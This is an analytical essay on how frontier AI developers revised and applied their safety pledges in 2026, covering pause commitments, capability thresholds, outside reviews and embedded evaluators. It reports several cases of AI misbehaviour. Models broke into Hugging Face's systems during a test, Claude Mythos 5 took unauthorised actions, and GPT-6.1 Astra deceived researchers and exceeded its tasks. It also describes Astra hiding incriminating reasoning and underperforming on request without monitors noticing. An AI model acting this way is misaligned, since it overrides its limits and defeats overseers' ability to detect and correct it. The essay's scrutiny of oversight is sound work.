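Some critics lost all trust in Anthropic's promises. According to GovAI, they complained that the company had made the commitment look more binding than it was and had not corrected people who took it that way. Others said the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The AI Safety Index's reviewers grouped the change with similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

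"Broken promise" is inaccurate if it means a breach. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections in place in February 2026, and it withdrew its promise to pause before any model had clearly required more. But a company makes such a promise in advance so that it can be held to it later, when stopping has become expensive. Withdrawing the promise as that time approaches defeats its purpose, even with a full explanation. People who joined Anthropic or defended it because of the 2023 text have a fair complaint.

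The new version is less safe on paper, though the loss is probably smaller in practice because Anthropic could have used the 2024 exception. The new version is clearly more honest. Outsiders checking whether Anthropic keeps its pledge gained reports with deadlines, but in a close race they can no longer point to any event that would oblige the company to stop.

Anthropic could still pause without the duty, and in late November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

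### How other developers' clauses work

Other companies also let rivals' conduct affect their pledges, and their clauses are easiest to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose a competitor releases a model that has no effective safeguards and helps novices make a known pathogen.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions if it met certain conditions, including announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor.

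Google DeepMind's clause was much looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The clause doesn't specify how many developers would have to decline, or how far Google could then depart from its own protocols.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop development at a "critical" level of risk, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. The list covered only outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools. Once a competitor's model with a dangerous ability was available, the same ability in a Meta model might no longer count as unique. Meta's threshold would then have risen without any edit to the text, so Meta would not need to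 invoke an exception.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy would have let the company lower its safeguards in this case. Since February 2026, it has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, so the newer policy is firmer on this point. A reader who looks only at the lost pause commitment could easily miss this.

All these clauses rest on a reasonable argument that if anyone can get dangerous help from one model, blocking it in another does less good. But the second model may be cheaper, more accurate or easier to use, so unblocking it could still make the help more available. One careless release might also lead several companies to loosen their safeguards, and each could then cite the others to justify loosening further. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows this process, but companies could each stay slightly more protective than the competitor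 they cite and still end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check because OpenAI must announce any use of it. Meta's is the hardest because a competitor's release can change what counts as critical without any visible sign.

### Moving the line for automated research

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Changing that threshold therefore changes when the duties can apply, and Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times.

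| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic promised to do then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress | Lower: ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Upper: stronger security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Its own plans for logging, testing and security research; delay only in the two competitive situations |
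| 3.1, April 2026 | A revised definition, with "some substantive changes" | No change listed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | No change listed |

"Double the rate of progress" is harder to reach than it sounds, because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year, or ninefold combined. Doubling that rate would take an 81-fold gain in one year, the equivalent of two normal years. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal figure, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

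AI could also double the speed of one part of the work without doubling the overall speed. If algorithms improved ninefold in a year while computing power still grew threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold. Progress would be one and a half times as fast as normal, well short of the threshold. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

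The July revision also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that without AI tools the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold, which is half the speed, and that the tools kept it at ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to catch the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and a steady pace suggests that the trend will continue. The rule fits that stated purpose, but a company in that position would rely on AI for much of its research, which is a reason for concern even if the pace is steady.

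These changes are arguably clarifications. Anthropic listed the revisions in its changelog and published redlines for versions 3.1 and 3.4. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. Some of the new wording also makes the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic can now act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and automation need only be a plausible cause.

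The suspicion arises partly because Anthropic revised the definition twice in under five months as its models approached the threshold. One change could also have made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 measured progress against a fixed period that ended in 2024. By July, Anthropic was comparing progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August the company was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 had come from factors other than AI. If that faster pace becomes part of the baseline, later progress has to be faster still to count as a doubling.

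Such details mattered because the result was close. Zinner recounts that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and nobody could measure that difference reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

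METR's broader estimate was just as uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts it at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

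The rule about steady progress probably didn't decide the August result, since progress was clearly speeding up, but the baseline might have. Anthropic's later disclosure counts against the idea that it rewrote the definition to avoid ever meeting the threshold. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, it disclosed that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met it. Under the February wording, which depended on what a model could do, Anthropic might have waited longer to say it had met the threshold.

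The November decision also fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives, because a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when that no longer forces it to stop. It isn't strong evidence for the argument, since a company selling shares has other reasons to warn investors about risks.

The larger weakening was in what Anthropic must do once the line is crossed. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised stronger security and a written case. It dropped both promises in February 2026, before it revised the definition in April and July.

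## What happened when models approached the promised limits

A capability threshold matters most when a model gets close to it, because the promised safeguards then start to take up the company's time and money. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026. Both companies have also held back training or models when no pledge clearly required it, which raises the question of how much the pledges contributed.

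### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Since October 2024, Anthropic had been required to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat it as having crossed that threshold. For Claude Opus 4, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for all its earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold either. It launched the model on 22 May 2025 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

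Anthropic called the step precautionary, which slightly understates the rule, because doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have launched under its older safeguards and spent months arguing about ambiguous tests. It applied the rule to each model separately and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, launched the same day, under the older safeguards.

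Outsiders could confirm some of this. Anyone with an account could try to get past the new classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The security measures for the model's weights were much harder to check, and eight days earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude more insiders.

The case is decent evidence that a pledge can get safeguards built in time. It shows little about whether Anthropic would have delayed a launch if they hadn't been ready, because the company declared them ready on the day it needed them.

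### OpenAI's Astra crosses the line

OpenAI had written a harsher rule for its highest level of danger, which it calls Critical. Under its framework, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra, and it announced the finding the next day.

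By 1 September OpenAI was sure, based on evidence described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra exploited these far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a malicious file.

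This is strong evidence that Astra belonged above the line, which OpenAI had drawn almost 16 months earlier in its April 2025 framework. The table compares the framework's provisions with what followed.

| What the framework provided | What OpenAI did | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules and continued the rest | OpenAI's own announcements |
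| Add safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or is forecast to | Isolated the work, encrypted saved copies of the model and extended monitoring | Descriptions of the measures, but no logs |
| OpenAI "expect[s]" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework | Anyone can look for a new version |
| Do not deploy until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Declared this on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September | Published test results, and whatever users can find by probing the model |
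| Publish the tests, reasons and safeguards for major deployments | Published a safety overview and system card on the day of release | The documents |

### Two pauses with different causes

OpenAI slowed its work that summer for two reasons, one of which came from the framework. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped some of Astra's training. The framework does not require a pause after an incident, so these pauses were voluntary.

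The finding about Astra led to the other pause. OpenAI stopped any work on the model if that work did not yet meet its stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting. It also said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

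It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, the internal use of its strongest models and their main training runs. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and its available reasoning.

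OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The share varies a lot between kinds of work and is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023. Using this much computing power for monitoring would suggest that the company took the danger seriously, since a publicity exercise could have used far less. But outsiders cannot audit OpenAI's estimate.

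They had little independent evidence of the slowdown either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Members of OpenAI's technical staff had also said at a security conference that week that the company was slowing its research. Because OpenAI had not announced a release date, nobody outside the company could work out how long the delay was.

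### Did OpenAI halt development?

Astra's development never stopped completely. Whether that broke the rule depends on when the duty to halt began and what was enough to end it.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It did not decide that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, and by then its new controls were in place. Even if the duty to halt began on 7 August, under the framework it lasted only until OpenAI had "specified" the necessary safeguards and controls. A company can specify a control by writing it down, which takes much less time than building it. The rule also appears in a column headed "guidelines".

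A critic could reply that Astra was just as dangerous before OpenAI finished its assessment on 1 September. The framework calls for "extreme caution" even with models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, though it requires extra safeguards for those models and doesn't expressly require a halt. The critic could also ask what safeguards the Critical level requires. An appendix to the framework gives examples of safeguards and controls for the High level. OpenAI's posts in August and September list the measures it took for Astra but don't set out a comparable standard for Critical, so readers can't tell whether those measures would meet one.

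It is hard to show that OpenAI clearly broke its rule, but the rule demanded much less than it seemed to. Most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected more than a selective pause, and OpenAI had a model on sale less than four weeks after its first warning.

There was also some doubt about who was applying the framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework leaves these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership, so a reorganisation would not have broken any rule. It could still have affected the quality of the advice, and the public could not tell whether it had.

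### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI argued that its own safeguards were good enough against malicious users and against a model that takes harmful action on its own. It did not rely on its competitor clause.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, a large improvement on Sol's 59%, but about one request in twelve still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, while its *GPT-6 Astra* announced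 that the model would reach all paying ChatGPT users within days.

To test whether the model would misbehave on its own, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking exercises and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The setup was close to what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The launch page two days later gave 48% for Sol on what seems to be the same evaluation. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but an outsider can't tell which figure is right or whether OpenAI changed the test in between.

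The zero for Astra is encouraging, but another OpenAI finding makes it harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this unprompted, and most of its tests pointed towards better behaviour. Still, tests and monitors are weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can fool them.

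OpenAI anticipated this problem in its framework. It suggests that if a model at the High or Critical level is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the case for safety should be "robust" to that ability. But it lists this only under "potential response". OpenAI treats the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. That argument is coherent, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakens it.

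### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing revision

At the end of September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, but it failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

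The cancellation is probably the clearest sign in these cases that a safety finding can lead a company to cancel a product. It is much less clear that the framework was responsible. One argument the framework allows for releasing a dangerous model is that the model consistently follows instructions, which OpenAI could hardly have claimed about GPT-6.1. But the framework sets no rate of deception at which OpenAI must cancel. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back an agent that ignores users' instructions.

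Outsiders learned of the decision from the press and could not examine the test results. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings applies to "major deployments", so a model that is never released may leave no public record. This gap matters because outsiders could learn more about where the company sets its limits from a cancelled model than from a released one.

OpenAI also does not seem to have published its revised framework by early December 2026. In August it had argued that it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewriting was already under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models in the framework's existing categories and against its High and Critical levels. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from research through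 to public release, which is much of what the revision was meant to cover. However, this web page describes current practice and does not replace the framework.

The delay matters because OpenAI will now write its rule for Critical models after deciding how to treat one. The rule may be better as a result, since OpenAI has learned what such a model requires. But OpenAI could also make what it did in August the new standard, which would remove the duty to halt without OpenAI ever having to say whether it had complied. Anyone comparing the versions should first check whether the duty to halt is still there.

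### Anthropic pauses without a promise

Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, yet it paused some of its work at least twice later that year.

The earlier pause was almost invisible while it was happening. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the pause with OpenAI's.

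The dates suggest that some of Anthropic's training was already on hold when it argued that no pause was required. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a company can pause training without considering it necessary. But people following the debate in August were probably wrong to think that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic hadn't.

The announcement of 30 November was more public and covered two separate decisions that headlines tended to merge. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

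Neither decision stops the company's work on AI. Existing models remain on sale, and the word "general" may allow Anthropic to give a new model to selected customers. Staff can also use stronger models internally during a pause in releases. As a separate trial limit on internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. In the essay announcing these measures, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long.

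The training delay has only a loose end condition. Anthropic could extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Neither that article nor *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives a measure of satisfactory progress or a separate condition for ending the pause in releases.

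Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap.

That remark also helps explain why Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the delay. The company had met its threshold for automated research, but a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind could reasonably deny having the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

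Under the old promise, any pause would have lasted until Anthropic met a security standard, which might have taken years. Anthropic instead chose a date and left itself free to judge the result. Six weeks of security work is still better than none, and it may be more than a company would have done if it had kept the old promise on paper and then argued that it didn't have to pause. But outsiders shouldn't treat the November delay as equivalent to the old commitment.

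Outsiders can't check much of the evidence Amodei offered, either. He said Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. If so, this was a real sacrifice, because those people would otherwise have been improving the next model. Outsiders can see that no new model has appeared, but they can't see when pretraining would have begun.

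Anthropic also had reasons to act that were unrelated to its policy. Prominent safety researchers had left, protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't support the idea that investors would punish a short pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to. The public evidence about November fits the first or third of these descriptions.

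### What the pledges added

When a pledge did apply, the company alone decided whether a model had triggered it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI treated a model as having triggered it before they were certain. That counts against the most cynical prediction, that a developer will always find its model just below the threshold. But the public learns that a model has reached a threshold only if the company announces it. If developers had faced ten close calls and declared two, outsiders would know about only those two and might conclude that the system worked every time.

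The declarations also caused fairly little delay. Anthropic launched Opus 4 on the day it activated the safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Astra seems at most a partial counterexample to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. OpenAI admitted that the model had crossed the threshold even though its text called for a halt, but it interpreted the halt narrowly enough to continue much of the work. Nobody yet knows how a developer would interpret an ambiguous test result if the honest answer meant stopping for a year.

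Voluntary restraint went at least as far as the restraint that pledges required. No pledge clearly required OpenAI's two-week pause, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra or either of Anthropic's pauses. But the companies were also under other pressure to hold back. They had just seen their own models break into other people's systems, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. These cases therefore don't show that pledges are useless, and nobody can say what OpenAI would have done about Astra if it had never written its framework.

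The framework clearly gave people something to argue about. Critics can quote the duty to halt and ask whether OpenAI complied. They can call Anthropic's six weeks too short, but not a violation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about the summer pauses when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw OpenAI's pause as a good sign and argued that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable standards of safety, whether that takes weeks or longer. This is sensible, since a fixed delay might be too long for one model and too short for another. But such a pause restrains a developer only if someone else knows the standard and can tell whether the model meets it. Anthropic could, without breaking a promise, start pretraining in January with its weights no safer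 than they were in November. The public would find out only if Anthropic, an employee or one of the evaluators now working inside the company reported it.

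## Getting evidence from inside the company

Outsiders can check a pledge about a company's internal conduct if the company lets a reviewer examine its records, or if someone who works there speaks up. Both routes can produce excellent evidence or almost none. Much depends on who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, whether the company can block publication, and what has to happen after a bad finding.

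### The reviews Anthropic has promised

An outside reviewer who checks Anthropic's procedures each year could, with access to the records, settle questions that the public can't, such as whether 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report. But Anthropic commissions this review itself, has set no rules about who may carry it out, and hasn't promised to publish the results or act on them. It could therefore ignore serious criticism every year without breaking its pledge to have the review done.

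The terms for outside review of Risk Reports are much more detailed. Anthropic must obtain one whenever a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide alone that a report meets this description.

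The trust can therefore overrule the company's executives about redactions, but not about whether a model counts as highly capable. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the research threshold, so it did not have to seek a review of that month's report. METR, which reviewed parts of the report anyway, thought Anthropic might well have reached the threshold.

The next report, due by the end of February 2027, will test the rule. Because Anthropic based its November declaration about the threshold on future models, it could argue that no model covered by the report has crossed the threshold and that it still doesn't need a review. That would be a strained reading, but the policy's wording allows it.

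Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions apply, and Anthropic must then arrange one. But the review may be private, and the policy doesn't specify who decides that. If the review stayed private, the public might never hear about it.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. They must know how safety tests can mislead, and their success must not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also rules out anyone who lives with, is related to or is romantically involved with someone who works there.

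These reviewers see nearly everything in the report, because Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, so there may be no outsider who reads the whole argument. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also assess whether the public redactions were justified.

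The main weakness is the timing. Suppose the chief executive and the officer approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the trust the next day. Anthropic has until 9 March to give it to the reviewers and asks for their comments within 30 days, so by 8 April. By then the company may have been acting on the report for more than a month. Anthropic says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's, and may later require this. Even if the review came first, a bad one would not oblige the company to stop anything.

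Employees are the other check on redactions, since those who receive the full report can object if the public version hides too much. In July 2026, Anthropic cut this group to a minimum of 200, citing its growth and the need to restrict some very sensitive information that bears on its risk assessment. Limiting access is a sensible precaution against leaks, but Anthropic chooses the recipients and hasn't promised to include people outside management or the teams that wrote the report.

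### What METR found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show what this kind of access can uncover. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

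METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so it published one review of the original text and another of the expected changes, and advised people to read the first. This was a good precaution, because publishing only the second would have hidden the mistakes that led to the corrections.

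The October review dealt with a different risk, that a model with wide access inside the company might act against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging safety research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's argument that this risk was low. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

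METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

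Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's protections would probably prevent much of the possible harm. METR's agreement that the risk was low depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, which Anthropic is working hard to expand. Anyone who quotes that agreement should add that METR's reasons may not hold for the next model.

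METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of how a monitor failed could help somebody defeat it. But because details of failures are more often sensitive than details of successes, even honest redactions can leave the public with too favourable a picture.

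The gap between the two versions was easier to see in the August report's estimate of research speed. The public version gave this only as less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

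METR's separate October assessment of research speed drew on far more than the report. Anthropic redacted it heavily, saying this protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

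### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this was too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators can't check those procedures by testing the model alone.

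In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would, among other things, check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI the same month.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, a power it had held over the October review (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and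 the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Team | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
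| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions of confidential material; limits on using what staff say |
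| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training and monitoring | OpenAI's general redaction and delay terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions; no results on models used only internally |
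| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model as it trains | Models' internal workings | OpenAI's general terms; it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Some of OpenAI's terms are quite good. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stressed Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promised to report what access Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also send its full findings, including those the public can't read, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

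But OpenAI decides on every request for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious restriction. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after alarming tests and published no record of them. An evaluator who had studied such a model under Transluce's terms could not have told the public what it found.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise of access?

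Transluce wrote that its arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four teams seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the teams could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an evaluator would find it hard to learn what staff had worried about before a launch. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

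Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its signed agreement with the White House and didn't mention what Altman had said. This could be the start of quiet erosion, because a company can replace a demanding promise with an easier one by reporting only on the easier one. It could also be a first step, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. As of early December 2026, Altman's September pledge can fairly be described as unmet, but it is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned it.

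Another limitation is that OpenAI's evaluators will mostly study how models behave and whether tests and monitors detect bad behaviour. That work is valuable, perhaps more so than a check on paperwork, but someone checking OpenAI's pledges needs different information. To find out whether the company obeyed its own rule to halt development of Astra, a reviewer would need the dates of decisions, the advice given to the people who made them, and a list of the work that continued.

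### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, only as much authority as Anthropic allows it, and close ties to the people it is supposed to check. METR has disclosed ties that might require an accountant to give up a client's audit. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

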